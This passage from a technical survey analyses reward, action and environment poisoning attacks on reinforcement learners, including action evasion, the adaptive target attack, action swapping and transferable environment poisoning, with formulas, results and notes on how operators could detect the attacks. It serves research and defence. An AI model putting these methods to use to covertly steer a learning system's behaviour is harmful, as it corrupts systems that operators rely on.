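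One difficulty remains in the proof because its condition on the learner's regret applies when nobody is attacking, but the false rewards here keep changing as the attacker's estimates improve. U2 avoids this problem because its penalties don't change once exploration ends.

An attacker who already knows the range of genuine rewards can gain the same advantage without collecting any data. In the ten-step example, an attacker who knows that rewards average between 0 and 1 can calculate $-9.05$ before training starts. The attacker must still see which action the learner takes in each state and be able to report a reward far below any genuine one.

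## Fixed reward penalties against deep reinforcement learning

U2 depends on learners visiting each state many times, which can't happen when a state is a list of joint angles and speeds that never exactly repeats. Yinglun Xu and colleagues designed attacks on deep reinforcement learning that require no estimation. The attacker picks a rule and a penalty before training starts and applies them until training ends or the attack budget runs out. It reads each state and action and, if the rule applies, subtracts the penalty from the reward, without needing to know what the reward was.

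### Training in a false environment

Xu and colleagues call their framework the *adversarial MDP attack*. The attacker defines an environment with the same states, actions and transitions as the real one but a different reward function, $\hat R$. At each step it changes the reward by

$$\Delta_t = \hat R(s_t,a_t) - R(s_t,a_t)$$

so the learner is really training in the false environment. Rakhsha and colleagues' white-box attack has the same form, but they calculate $\hat R$ from the true rewards and transitions.

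To predict what the learner will do, Xu and colleagues assume that it is efficient. They first define a distance $d$ between actions. For a short list of actions, $d$ is 0 if two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. For continuous actions such as motor settings, it is the straight-line distance divided by the largest distance possible, so it also runs from 0 to 1. An efficient learner that trains for $T$ steps in any fixed environment satisfies, with probability at least $1-p$,

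$$V^{\pi_0} \ge V^* - \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\left(a_t, \pi^*(s_t)\right) \le \delta$$

where $V$ is now a policy's expected total reward per episode, $\pi_0$ is the best policy it learns, and $p$, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are all small. In words, the learner finds a nearly optimal policy and spends most of its training close to the optimal actions. Because $\hat R$ never changes, the assumption covers the false environment too.

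This is a strong assumption for deep reinforcement learning, which sometimes fails to learn a task even without an attack. The limit on $\delta$ also covers all of training, including the early stage when the learner knows nothing. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues made the even stronger assumption that the learner always finds the optimal policy.

If the assumption holds, the attacker wants a false environment where the policies that look best perform badly in the real environment. It also wants the false rewards to match the real ones for the actions that look best in the false environment, which limits how much it has to change the rewards.

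### Why random corruption does little

The simplest attack in the framework, and the baseline for the others, adds a fixed amount $\Delta$ to the reward with probability $\kappa$ at each step, whatever the agent is doing. A policy with mean episode length $L$ therefore gains an expected $\kappa\Delta L$ per episode. When all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and the attack achieves nothing.

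When episodes vary in length, it matters whether the attacker adds or subtracts reward. In MountainCar, an underpowered car loses one point per step until it reaches the top of a hill. Subtracting more points only strengthens the incentive to finish quickly. Adding points could make the learner prefer longer episodes, but the bonus would have to average more than 1 point per step. An attacker who can add at most 2.5 points at a time, as in the experiments, would have to corrupt over 40 per cent of steps. Xu and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on Acrobot, a similar task with a swinging two-part arm. When they removed the limits on how often the attacker could act, adding reward did serious damage, but the learner could still find the best policies when reward was subtracted.

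Reversing the sign of every reward makes the best policy in the false environment the worst one in the real environment. The robust algorithm mentioned earlier was tested against this attack. But the attacker has to change every reward, so a budget of 1 per cent of steps runs out almost immediately. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, sign reversal lowered the best score of the algorithm TD3 only from 3,502 to 3,157. The algorithm SAC scored 3,521 under attack and 3,496 without it.

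### Action evasion and action inducing

Both of the main attacks use a randomly generated reference policy, $\bar\pi$. *Action evasion* penalises the agent whenever its action is close to the reference policy's:

$$\Delta_t = -\Delta\,\mathbb{1}\left[d\left(a_t,\bar\pi(s_t)\right) < r\right]$$

When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, two actions are "close" only if they are identical, so the learner comes to believe that one arbitrary action in each state is bad. Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a maze that has several crossroads, each with only one direction leading to the exit. If there are ten crossroads with four directions each, the chance that the attacker penalises the right direction at one or more of them is $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94 per cent, and one is enough to keep the agent from ever reaching the exit. The attack does little harm in an open room, because the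 agent can walk around any penalised step.

*Action inducing* does the opposite and penalises everything except the reference policy's actions:

$$\Delta_t = -\Delta\,\mathbb{1}\left[d\left(a_t,\bar\pi(s_t)\right) \ge r\right]$$

The learner then adopts the random policy, which in the open room would wander without finding the exit. Action inducing works in more environments, but it requires more penalties at first. MountainCar has three actions, so an untrained agent choosing at random is penalized on about two thirds of its steps under action inducing and one third under action evasion.

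The theorems for both attacks require a penalty large enough to outweigh whatever the agent gains by ignoring it. The learner then settles on the best policy that avoids the penalty. For a short list of actions, the expected number of corrupted steps is at most

$$(1-p)\,\delta\,T + pT$$

With $\delta = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$, that is about 3 per cent of training. On MountainCar, the number of steps the attacker corrupted fell towards zero after the first few rounds of training.

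The attacker could also give the agent a bonus for following the random policy. Xu and colleagues tried this in their first version, and it had no effect on CartPole, however large the bonus. An agent that keeps the pole upright for longer has more chances to collect bonuses, so good policies can benefit from the attack more than bad ones.

### What happened in the experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on eight control tasks. Four have a short list of actions (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot), and four are simulated robots with continuous actions (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer). They used six learning algorithms, two for each task, and averaged ten runs of every combination. They tested the learner's policy at regular intervals and recorded its highest score. This is a demanding test for an attacker, because the attack fails if the learner has a good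 policy at any point in training.

These are the average best scores on Hopper:

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps corrupted | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
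| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Action evasion stopped SAC from ever learning to hop when it corrupted 2 per cent of steps, but had almost no effect at 0.5 per cent. Between those rates, results varied greatly from run to run. The paper gives a "variance" of 1,134 at 1 per cent, presumably a standard deviation, in which case some runs probably collapsed while others hardly suffered. This variation may also explain why action inducing was less effective at 2 per cent than at 1 per cent.

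The crossroads argument may not explain the Hopper results. The attacker penalised every action within 2 units of the random reference policy's action. Hopper has three motors with settings from −1 to 1, so no action is more than 1.73 units from setting all three to 0. If the reference policy mostly chose moderate settings, nearly every action would have been penalised, and the agent could have reduced its losses only by falling over and ending the episode. A score of 55 would fit that explanation. But the attacker would then have used up its budget early, which would make it harder to explain why the agent never recovered.

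Neither attack was consistently better. Action evasion did much more damage to the DDPG algorithm on HalfCheetah, and action inducing did more to a dueling DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, on MountainCar. Some attacks failed, including against a dueling DQN on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that the learner may not have been efficient in the sense they assume. In their first version, action evasion with a random reference policy also failed on LunarLander against a different learner, a double dueling DQN, so the task may be part of the reason. Random corruption was usually the weakest of the three attacks.

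### Rare changes, but large ones

The attack corrupted only 2 per cent of steps, but each change was large. Xu and colleagues list each task's maximum episode length and its highest and lowest episode scores. Dividing the difference between the scores by the length gives the range of the average reward per step, which is a natural comparison for the size of the penalties.

| Task | Range of average reward per step | Largest change | Ratio | Limit per episode, as a share of the score range |
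|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 1.2 | 4 | 3.3 | 67% |
| MountainCar | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 200% |
| Acrobot | 0.8 | 4 | 5.0 | 125% |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 42 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Hopper | 4 | 25 | 6.3 | 63% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Swimmer | 0.12 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 67% |

Each change was therefore between three and seven times the range. According to the paper's text, the total change within an episode stayed below the difference between the best and worst scores, but on MountainCar and Acrobot the limit exceeded that difference. LunarLander had the smallest ratio, which may have contributed to the failures there.

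Large changes can be very easy to detect. In MountainCar the genuine reward is always −1, and the attacker changes it to −3.5. In CartPole it is always 1, and the attacker changes it to −4. An operator who rejected impossible values would find every corrupted record in both tasks. On Hopper, a good policy earns about 3.5 per step, so a penalty of 25 produces a reward of around −21, which would stand out in any plot. But in LunarLander a change of 4 could easily pass for ordinary variation, because the agent gains or loses 100 points when it lands or crashes.

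Making the changes rare helps the attacker only if the operator checks a small sample. If 2 per cent of rewards are false, an operator who compares 100 random records with the true rewards has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. At 0.5 per cent the chance drops to 39 per cent, but at that level the attack did little to SAC. The timing of the check also matters, because if the attack is working, the agent soon learns to avoid the penalised actions, so records from late in training may contain hardly any false rewards.

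The attacker can reduce the penalties only so far. In tests where the agent chose from a short list of actions, small penalties had little effect on the learned policy, larger ones had more, and beyond a certain size further increases made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest adding a bonus for the desired actions so that the penalty for other actions can be smaller, but the attacker then has to keep adding the bonus.

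Xu and colleagues chose changes larger than the range because a formula in their first version gives a penalty that is certain to be sufficient, and that penalty is always at least as large as the range. A smaller penalty might also work, and nobody has established the smallest one that works on these tasks.

### Steering the learner to a chosen policy

Action evasion and action inducing only make the agent perform badly. Xu and Singh adapted the idea for an attacker with a target policy, $\pi^\dagger$. Their *adaptive target attack* makes the penalty proportional to the distance from the target action:

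$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta\, d\left(a, \pi^\dagger(s)\right)$$

The rule is fixed before training and, despite its name, doesn't adapt to the learner. The attacker only has to store the target policy and look up its action at each step. With a short list of actions, the attack subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward for every action except the target. With continuous actions, the penalty is smaller the closer the action is to the target, so the learner can tell which direction is better.

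The total change follows directly from the rule, since it is $\Delta$ times the sum of all the distances. Suppose the target policy is the best one in the false environment and the learner is efficient there. Its average distance from the target is then at most $\delta + p$ in expectation, so the expected total change is at most

$$(\delta + p)\,\Delta\, T$$

The limit is 43,200 over the 240,000 steps that Xu and Singh used for MountainCar, or 0.18 per step, when $\delta = 0.05$, $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 3$.

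Xu and Singh also proved that, among all attacks that change the reward for an action by at most $\Delta\, d(a,\pi^\dagger(s))$, theirs gives the target policy the largest possible lead over every other policy, because the attacker always subtracts as much as this restriction allows. The journal version, *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the attack as needing the smallest change per step of any attack in its framework. The preprint's restriction rules out bonuses for target actions, but such bonuses can reduce the largest change further. In the two-state example, a mixture of bonuses and penalties works with changes of only 0.55.

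### How close the learner gets

Xu and Singh compared their attack with two simpler ones. The *greedy* attack adds $\Delta$ to the reward for the target action and subtracts $\Delta$ from the reward for any other. The *neighbourhood* attack, for continuous actions, applies the full penalty to any action more than a distance $r$ from the target and none to closer ones. If $r$ is large, the learner can settle on an action some distance from the target, and if $r$ is small, it may never find the unpenalised region.

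Without a limit on the total change to the rewards, the greedy attack brought the learner about as close to the target as the adaptive target attack did, but with a much larger total change. The neighbourhood attack made a larger total change and left the learner farther away. The differences were clearer when all the attacks had the same total budget. On MountainCar, with changes of 3 and a budget averaging 0.3 per step, the greedy attack used up its budget in the first tenth of training. The learner then received only unaltered rewards, many of which contradicted what it had learned. The adaptive target attack's budget lasted longer. Even after it ran out, the learner moved away from the target only slowly, because it seldom tried anything else.

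The preprint also reports the average distance between the learner's actions and the target's on four other tasks, with no limit on the total change. A *random* target policy is randomly generated, an *expert* one performs as well as an efficient learner can, and a *medium* one is roughly halfway between. Each cell gives the distance without an attack, then with one.

| Task and learner | Penalty $\Delta$ | Random target | Medium target | Expert target |
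|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, double dueling DQN | 5 | 0.68 → 0.02 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| CartPole, dueling DQN | 5 | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 20 | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.54 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 30 | 0.31 → 0.10 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.30 |

For Acrobot and CartPole, the distance is the share of steps on which the agent departed from the target. On Acrobot, the attack reduced that share from 68 to 2 per cent for the random target. On CartPole, the agent under attack still departed from the expert target on nearly a quarter of its steps.

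The Walker2d results are much weaker. Under attack, the learner's average distance from the medium target was 0.33, slightly more than the distance of 0.31 between an unattacked learner and a random policy. Because the averages in the table cover all of training, the final policies were probably closer to the target than those figures.

The attack also required large reward changes on the robots. The average change per step is the penalty times the distance. For the medium target on Walker2d, it is 9.9, twice the range of the average reward per step in the earlier table. For the expert target on Hopper, it is 4.2, slightly more than the range. For a random target on Acrobot, it is only 0.1, about an eighth of the range.

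### Choosing the penalty

The bound on the total change applies only if the penalty is large enough to make the target policy the best one, and the attack gives the attacker no way to tell whether it is. In the two-state example, the only genuine reward is 1 for staying in state 2, but the attacker wants the agent to stay in state 1 and leave state 2.

With a constant penalty of 0.5 for both non-target actions, staying in state 2 still earns 0.5. An agent that always stays where it is scores 0.25, while the target policy scores 0, so a competent learner will not adopt the target policy. A penalty of 1.1 works, as it did for the attacker with full knowledge, and so does any other penalty above 1, but any penalty below 1 fails completely.

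The penalty has to outweigh everything the agent gains later by disobeying, not just the largest single reward. Someone who watched the rewards in this example might still guess the threshold, because the largest reward is 1. But suppose that under the target policy a robot leaves a door shut and waits outside for no reward, while on the other side it would earn 1 at every step by following the same policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening the door is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the penalty for opening it must exceed 9 even though no single reward is larger than 1. An attacker who doesn't know what is behind the door can't work this out.

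Xu and Singh found such failures in practice. When the penalty was very small, the learner was sometimes about as far from the target as it would have been without an attack. An attacker who notices this can raise the penalty during training, but that changes the false environment, so the assumption of an efficient learner no longer applies directly. The attacker can instead start with a huge penalty, as Rangi and colleagues' attacker does, if the system accepts rewards that extreme.

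### The hidden cost of a target policy

The adaptive target attack needs no knowledge of the environment once the attacker has a target policy. Xu and Singh obtained the medium and expert targets for their experiments by training an efficient learner in the same environment and saving its policy at suitable moments. The expert for HalfCheetah scores 12,766, which requires knowing a great deal about how the robot moves. The target policy therefore gives the attacker much of what the transition probabilities would be useful for, even though the attacker doesn't have the probabilities themselves.

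Xu and Singh argue that an attacker may want the agent to learn a good policy because the attacker may care about one particular behaviour, and because a high-scoring policy is harder to recognise as malicious. This is reasonable, but the goal makes the attack harder in practice, since an attacker who wants a robot to walk well and also do something harmful must first find out how to make it walk. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, who use the adaptive target attack as a baseline, likewise had to train their target policies in advance.

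Action evasion also works better with this kind of knowledge. Penalising an expert's actions instead of random ones discourages the behaviour that good policies share. In the Swimmer comparison with VA2C-P, action evasion with a random reference policy cut the average reward per episode by about half, to 14.75. A medium reference policy reduced it to 7.08, and an expert one to −2.16.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with an expert policy no longer fits their black-box setting. In their first version, the attack was called "learned policy evasion", and the attacker could train in the environment for as many steps as the learner did, which was 80,000 for MountainCar and 600,000 for each of the robots. When the attacker used an expert reference policy and corrupted 4 per cent of steps, a dueling DQN on MountainCar never scored above −200, the lowest possible score. The attacker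 trained its policy with a different algorithm from the learner's, so it still didn't need to know how the learner worked.

There are easier ways to get a competent policy. An attacker who can read the logs of an earlier, unattacked learner could use behaviour cloning to copy it without acting in the environment. For a standard simulator, the attacker might download a trained policy. Neither method works for a private system whose logs the attacker has never seen.

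Some targets don't require a trained policy. Someone who wants a music service to promote one artist can penalise every track by anyone else. The attacker needs to know what the actions mean, but not how listeners respond to them. But nearly every track recommended at the start of training is by another artist, so the attacker would have to alter almost every reward until the recommender began to change.

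## Attacks through actions and through the environment

The penalties in the previous section work only if the attacker can change the reward. In some systems the attacker can't, for example when a robot calculates its reward from sensors sealed inside its body. The attacker may still be able to change the agent's actions before they reach the environment, or change the environment itself.

### Swapping actions

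In the simplest attack that Liu and Lai consider, the attacker swaps two actions. When the agent chooses the best action, the attacker carries out the target policy's action instead, and vice versa. The target policy then appears to be the best, so a competent learner adopts it. Once it does, however, the attacker has to intervene at nearly every step, and because each intervention carries out the best action, the agent receives as much reward as it would have without the attack.

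Their *α-portion attack* avoids both problems by leaving target actions alone. When the agent chooses any other action, the attacker carries out the target action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the worst available action with probability $\alpha$. "Worst" means the action with the lowest $Q^\dagger(s,a)$, the expected reward from taking $a$ once and following the target policy for the rest of the episode. To the learner, every non-target action then appears to be worth

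$$(1-\alpha)\,V^\dagger(s) + \alpha \min_{a} Q^\dagger(s,a) = V^\dagger(s) - \alpha\,\Delta(s)$$

where $V^\dagger(s)$ is the value of following the target policy and $\Delta(s)$ is the gap between that and the worst action.

Suppose a music service chooses between songs A, B and C, which listeners like on 60, 50 and 20 per cent of plays, and the attacker wants it to play B. With $\alpha = 1$, the attacker plays C whenever the service chooses A. The service records C's likes under A, so its estimate for A is 20 per cent and it settles on B. The attacker could not promote C this way, because no song is liked less than C and so A and B cannot be made to look worse than it.

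In general, the target policy must have a worse alternative in every state. An attacker who doesn't know the environment cannot check this beforehand, and Liu and Lai acknowledge that the number of swaps may grow in proportion to time if the condition fails. With only two actions per state, the attack is pointless, because a target policy that beats the only alternative in every state is already the best one. In the two-state example from earlier sections, the target policy earns nothing and no substitute earns less, so this attack cannot enforce it.

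When the condition holds, the learner's regret limits the cost, as it does for reward penalties. Each departure from the target loses at least $\alpha\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in any state at any step. If the regret over $T$ steps is at most $\mathcal R(T)$, the expected number of departures, and therefore of swaps, is at most

$$\frac{\mathcal R(T)}{\alpha\,\Delta_{\min}}$$

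For the music service, a regret of 100 allows at most 333 departures with $\alpha = 1$ and 3,333 with $\alpha = 0.1$. An attacker who knows the environment should therefore choose $\alpha = 1$.

### Finding the worst action

The black-box version, LCB-H, has to learn which action is worst while the attack is under way. The attacker estimates $Q^\dagger$ from the steps it observes, subtracts a margin of error from each estimate, and uses the non-target action with the lowest result as its harmful substitute. If it has tried an action $N$ times at step $h$ of an $H$-step episode, the margin is

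$$\left(e(H-h)+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2SAT/p)}{N}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $p$ is the accepted chance of error. Actions with little data have wide margins, so the attacker tries them early on. Some of these early substitutes turn out to be good actions, which makes disobeying the target policy look better than it should.

To estimate $Q^\dagger$, the attacker needs episodes in which the executed actions follow the target policy after the action being evaluated. With $\alpha = 1$, it would rarely see any until the learner had adopted the target policy, so LCB-H sets $\alpha = 1/H$. In a ten-step episode, even if the learner chooses non-target actions at all nine remaining steps, the executed actions still follow the target policy throughout those steps with probability $0.9^9 \approx 39$ per cent. The attacker gives these episodes extra weight to compensate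 for those in which its own attack caused a departure from the target policy. The weight never exceeds $(10/9)^9 \approx 2.6$, which keeps the estimates fairly stable.

With probability at least $1-4p$, the number of swaps is at most

$$\frac{H\left(\mathcal R(T) + 2H^2\sqrt{\ln(1/p)\,\mathcal R(T)}\right)}{\Delta_{\min}} + \frac{307\,SAH^4\ln(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

The second term comes from finding the worst actions and grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so if regret grows more slowly than $T$, the number of swaps does too. As in Rangi and colleagues' attack, however, the learner faces an environment that changes as the attacker's estimates improve. The theorem therefore requires a limit on *dynamic regret*, the shortfall against whichever policy is best in each episode. This is a stronger condition than an ordinary no-regret guarantee. For one algorithm, UCB-H, Liu and Lai proved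 logarithmic growth without this assumption, though the bound contains a factor of $H^{10}$, which is ten billion for ten-step episodes.

The simulations used a ring of ten states, where the agent could stay or move one or two places in either direction, and a small grid with 12 states and four actions. Each run lasted a billion ten-step episodes and took about 20 hours on one processor core. Against three no-regret algorithms, the number of swaps and the number of departures from the target both grew logarithmically, and LCB-H nearly matched the white-box attack. But the white-box attacker also used $\alpha = 1/H$, and its bound would have been ten times lower with $\alpha = 1$.

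The simulation results are more favorable to the attacker than the theorem's bound. On the ring, average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so $\Delta_{\min}$ was at most 0.6. The second term of the bound is therefore at least 11.7 billion swaps, more than the ten billion steps in the run.

### Practising on another learner

An attacker can also change what the agent's actions lead to, without changing the actions themselves. In *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, Hang Xu and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem for the attacker. The attacker's state is the learner's current policy and the changes made so far, and its action is a further change to the environment's settings. Between changes, the learner trains in the altered environment for a fixed number of steps.

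The attacker tries to minimise a cost that compares the learner's behaviour in the altered environment with the target policy's behaviour in the original one. If $P_u$ and $P_0$ are the altered and original transition probabilities and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the cost can be written as

$$\sum_{s,a} q(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\left[D\big(P_u \,\|\, P_0\big) + \sum_{s'} P_u(s' \mid s,a)\, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right]$$

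where $q(s)$ is the share of time the learner spends in state $s$, and both distributions in the first divergence are for the pair $(s,a)$. The first part measures how much the attacker has changed the environment, and the second how far the learner is from the target policy.

The attacker learns its strategy on a practice learner whose algorithm it knows, resetting the learner and the environment after each attempt. It then applies the strategy to the real learner. Hang Xu and colleagues expect the strategy to transfer because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how quickly a learner finds it. In the easier of their two black-box cases, the attacker doesn't know the real learner's algorithm but can read its current policy. In the harder case, the attacker sees only states and actions, which a small neural network condenses into five numbers that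 describe the learner's behaviour. In both cases, the attacker knows exactly how the environment works and how each of the environment's settings affects it.

The main test used a four-by-four grid of simulated mountains with adjustable heights. The agent lost a point per step until it reached its destination, and the attacker wanted it to take a different route there. An attacker with full knowledge of a Q-learner got it to choose the desired action in 95 per cent of the target states by the end of training. An attack based on the Fast Adaptive Attack, which altered rewards instead, achieved 85 per cent. The two attacks had no common budget because heights and rewards are measured in different units.

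For the transfer tests, Hang Xu and colleagues trained strategies on three table-based practice learners (Q-learning, Sarsa and Monte Carlo learning) and used each strategy against all three kinds of learner. Every combination passed 80 per cent within 3,000 steps. Strategies trained on Q-learning worked best and those trained on Monte Carlo learning worst. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Q-learning's greater exploration, but they list the same exploration rate of 0.1 for all three algorithms, so something else may be responsible. In the harder black-box setting, the attack eventually did as well as the white-box one, but it took longer because the attacker first had to collect data on the learner's behaviour.

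In these successful attacks, the target behaviour was fairly compatible with the learner's objective, since the attacker's route still led to a goal the learner wanted to reach. *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* (Bector, Aradhya and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with target behaviour that conflicted with the learner's objective. The attacker's training got stuck on a poor strategy and had not recovered after about 20,000 episodes. The paper attributes this to the combined cost, which can give similar scores to an accurate attack that needs moderate changes and a less accurate one that needs small changes. Its own version keeps accuracy in the attacker's reward and uses effort to adjust how far ahead the attacker plans. This version found better strategies, but it only works in environments with a finite number of states.

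### An unknown learner in an unknown environment

*Spiking Pitch Black* drops the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. Without that knowledge, the attacker cannot calculate the cost above, so Hang Xu and colleagues replace it with a comparison of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the attacker observes.

A neural network called an *encoder* condenses a trajectory into a short list of numbers, $z$. Two other networks use $z$ to make predictions about a different trajectory from the same stage of training. One predicts the learner's action in each state, and the other predicts the next state. To make both predictions possible, $z$ has to capture the learner's policy and the way the environment responds. The attacker also encodes examples of the behaviour it wants, which gives $z^*$, and minimises

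$$(1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{z \cdot z^*}{\|z\|\,\|z^*\|}\right) + \omega\,\frac{\|e - e_0\|}{\|e_{\text{limit}} - e_0\|}$$

The first term is zero when the two encodings point in the same direction. The second is the distance between the current settings $e$ and the original ones $e_0$, as a share of the largest distance allowed. The weight $\omega$ controls how much priority the attacker gives to keeping its changes small.

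On a six-by-six version of the mountain grid, this attack performed about as well as the earlier attack, which required knowledge of the environment. After practising on a Q-learner, the attacker made Q-learning and Sarsa learners adopt the whole target policy within 500 episodes. A Monte Carlo learner had adopted 80 per cent of it by then. Training the strategy took 23 hours on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 19 for the attacker who knew the environment, but the attack itself took 30 seconds.

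The changes were large. With $\omega = 0$, the altered terrain was 21.55 units from the original when the attack succeeded completely, and with $\omega = 0.5$ it was 16.11. The paper also reports these figures as 54 and 40 per cent of the settings altered, but each percentage is the distance divided by 40, so it is probably the distance as a share of the limit. Asking for smaller changes made the strategy harder to learn. Training took 300 episodes with $\omega = 0.1$ and 800 with $\omega = 0.5$.

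The second test used LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land between two flags. The attacker could change only the strength and direction of the wind, once every 80 episodes. Its goal was to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. When the practice learner and the real one used the same algorithm, a deep Q-network adopted this behaviour within two rounds of changes and a PPO learner within three. Attack strategies learned on either of these algorithms also worked on the other within three rounds, while vanilla policy gradient, which learns more slowly, took ten.

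This is the strongest evidence that environment poisoning can work on deep reinforcement learning with little prior knowledge. Controlling two wind settings is also more realistic than setting a height for every cell. But an attack counted as successful if the learner's trajectory was at least 90 per cent similar to the target according to the attacker's own encoder, which doesn't directly measure how often the craft failed to land. Hang Xu and colleagues also plotted 500 encoded trajectories from poisoned learners and from the target policy, and the two sets overlapped. The learners kept hovering in the original environment, so the harm persisted without the altered wind.

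The attacker also needs examples of the desired behaviour. For LunarLander, the researchers got them by changing the rewards and training an agent to hover. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtained their target policy in a similar way.

### False transitions without a model

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attack without a practice stage. The attacker changes the data, including the rewards, as the learner receives it, and improves the attack with each batch. The attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities or the learner's algorithm, but needs a list of every state that can follow each state-action pair. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker could compile this list by watching the agent before or during the attack.

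Although they call this environment poisoning, the real environment stays the same. With probability $\delta(s,a)$, the attacker replaces the reported next state with a random one from its list. If the list for that pair has $n$ entries, the learner sees the transition probabilities

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\delta)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{\delta}{n}$$

for every state $s'$ on the list. The attacker can make an action's outcome more random but can't direct it towards a particular state, so changing the rewards does much of the work.

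As in Ma and colleagues' attack on stored data, the attacker looks for the smallest changes that make the target actions best by a chosen margin. Their attacker could calculate the learner's estimated transition probabilities from the dataset, but here each record supplies only one sample of the next state. Estimating the gradient without bias under the obvious method, penalising the squared error in the Bellman equation, would require two independent next states from the same state and action, but a running environment normally provides only one.

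Li and colleagues get around this by keeping separate running estimates of the false reward $\bar r$ and the desired Q values $\bar Q$. After each record, the attacker moves $\bar r(s,a)$ a little towards

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\bar Q\big(s', \pi^\dagger(s')\big)$$

which is the reward that would make the Bellman equation hold for that sample. It then adjusts $\bar Q$ to reduce the reward changes and restore the margin, and adjusts $\delta$ in a similar way.

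Li and colleagues tested the method on one maze, with five repetitions and Q-learning as the only learning algorithm. The agent stayed where it was 70 per cent of the time, lost 1 point per move and 5 for entering undesirable cells, and gained 10 for reaching the exit. The attacker wanted it to move down instead of right from the first cell, which would take it through the undesirable cells. The learner did so, and its Q value for moving down exceeded the alternatives by 1.0, exactly the margin the attacker had chosen. There is no proof that the method converges.

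The test also avoided two practical difficulties. In every round, the environment produced one record for each combination of state and action, so the attacker never had to wait for the learner to explore. The records also didn't form a continuous episode, so the attacker didn't have to keep them consistent with one another. In an ordinary episode, if the attacker reports that the agent has moved to cell 8 when it is in cell 5, the next record will start from cell 5. A simple check that each record begins where the last one ended would expose the attack, unless the attacker also falsified the agent's current position.

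### Several learners at once

Some attackers may want to influence a whole group of learners. In *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Hang Xu (2023) trained an attack strategy on three learners and used it on 15 others, each in its own copy of the mountain grid. The attacker had to alter each copy separately, and all 15 learners adopted the target policy within three rounds of changes. A strategy trained on a single Q-learner was about as effective, but the 15 learners progressed less evenly. Xu argues that uniform progress makes detection less likely because no learner stands out.

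In *Poisoning the Well*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that makes the same change to the environment for every learner. They compare it to a game developer who steers all players towards some behaviour with each new release. The attacker records each learner's latest action in each state, condenses each learner's record into a probability distribution, and averages the distributions so that the same strategy can handle groups of different sizes. Even during practice, the attacker relies only on behaviour it can observe. On the mountain grid, the attack led whole groups to adopt the target behaviour, and the strategy transferred to groups of other sizes.

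When learners affect one another, an attacker may be able to reach the rest through one of them. In *federated* reinforcement learning, several learners train separately and a server combines their updates. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that poisons one participant's local environment, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such attacks can exploit the combining step as well as the learning. The attacker in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) changes only the policy of another agent that shares the learner's environment. For example, an attacker might be able to put their own car on the road but not alter the road. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (2025) shows that in a certain class of games, corrupting the rewards one learner observes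 can keep the group from its equilibrium, while the total change to those rewards grows more slowly than time.

Having more learners to attack doesn't always help the attacker. Liu and Lai's *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows limits on what an attacker can achieve by changing only actions or only rewards. An attacker who could change both succeeded, with the total amount of manipulation growing more slowly than time.

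### How the routes compare

| Attack | Needs beforehand | Controls | How an operator could notice | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai | A target policy with a worse alternative in every state | Executed actions | Comparing commands with movements | 12 states |
| Hang Xu and colleagues, 2021 | Full model of the environment, practice learner | Height of every cell | Inspecting the terrain | Small grids |
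| Hang Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Resettable environment, practice learner, examples of the target behaviour | Heights, or wind strength and direction | Inspecting the terrain or measuring the wind | LunarLander, with continuous states |
| Li and colleagues | Possible next states for each action | Reported rewards and next states | Checking that records join up | One small maze |

LCB-H requires the least preparation, but the attacker must be able to override any action throughout training. On a physical robot, a sensor that records the actual steering angle would reveal the overrides. They would be harder to spot in a software service that logs only the decisions it sends out.

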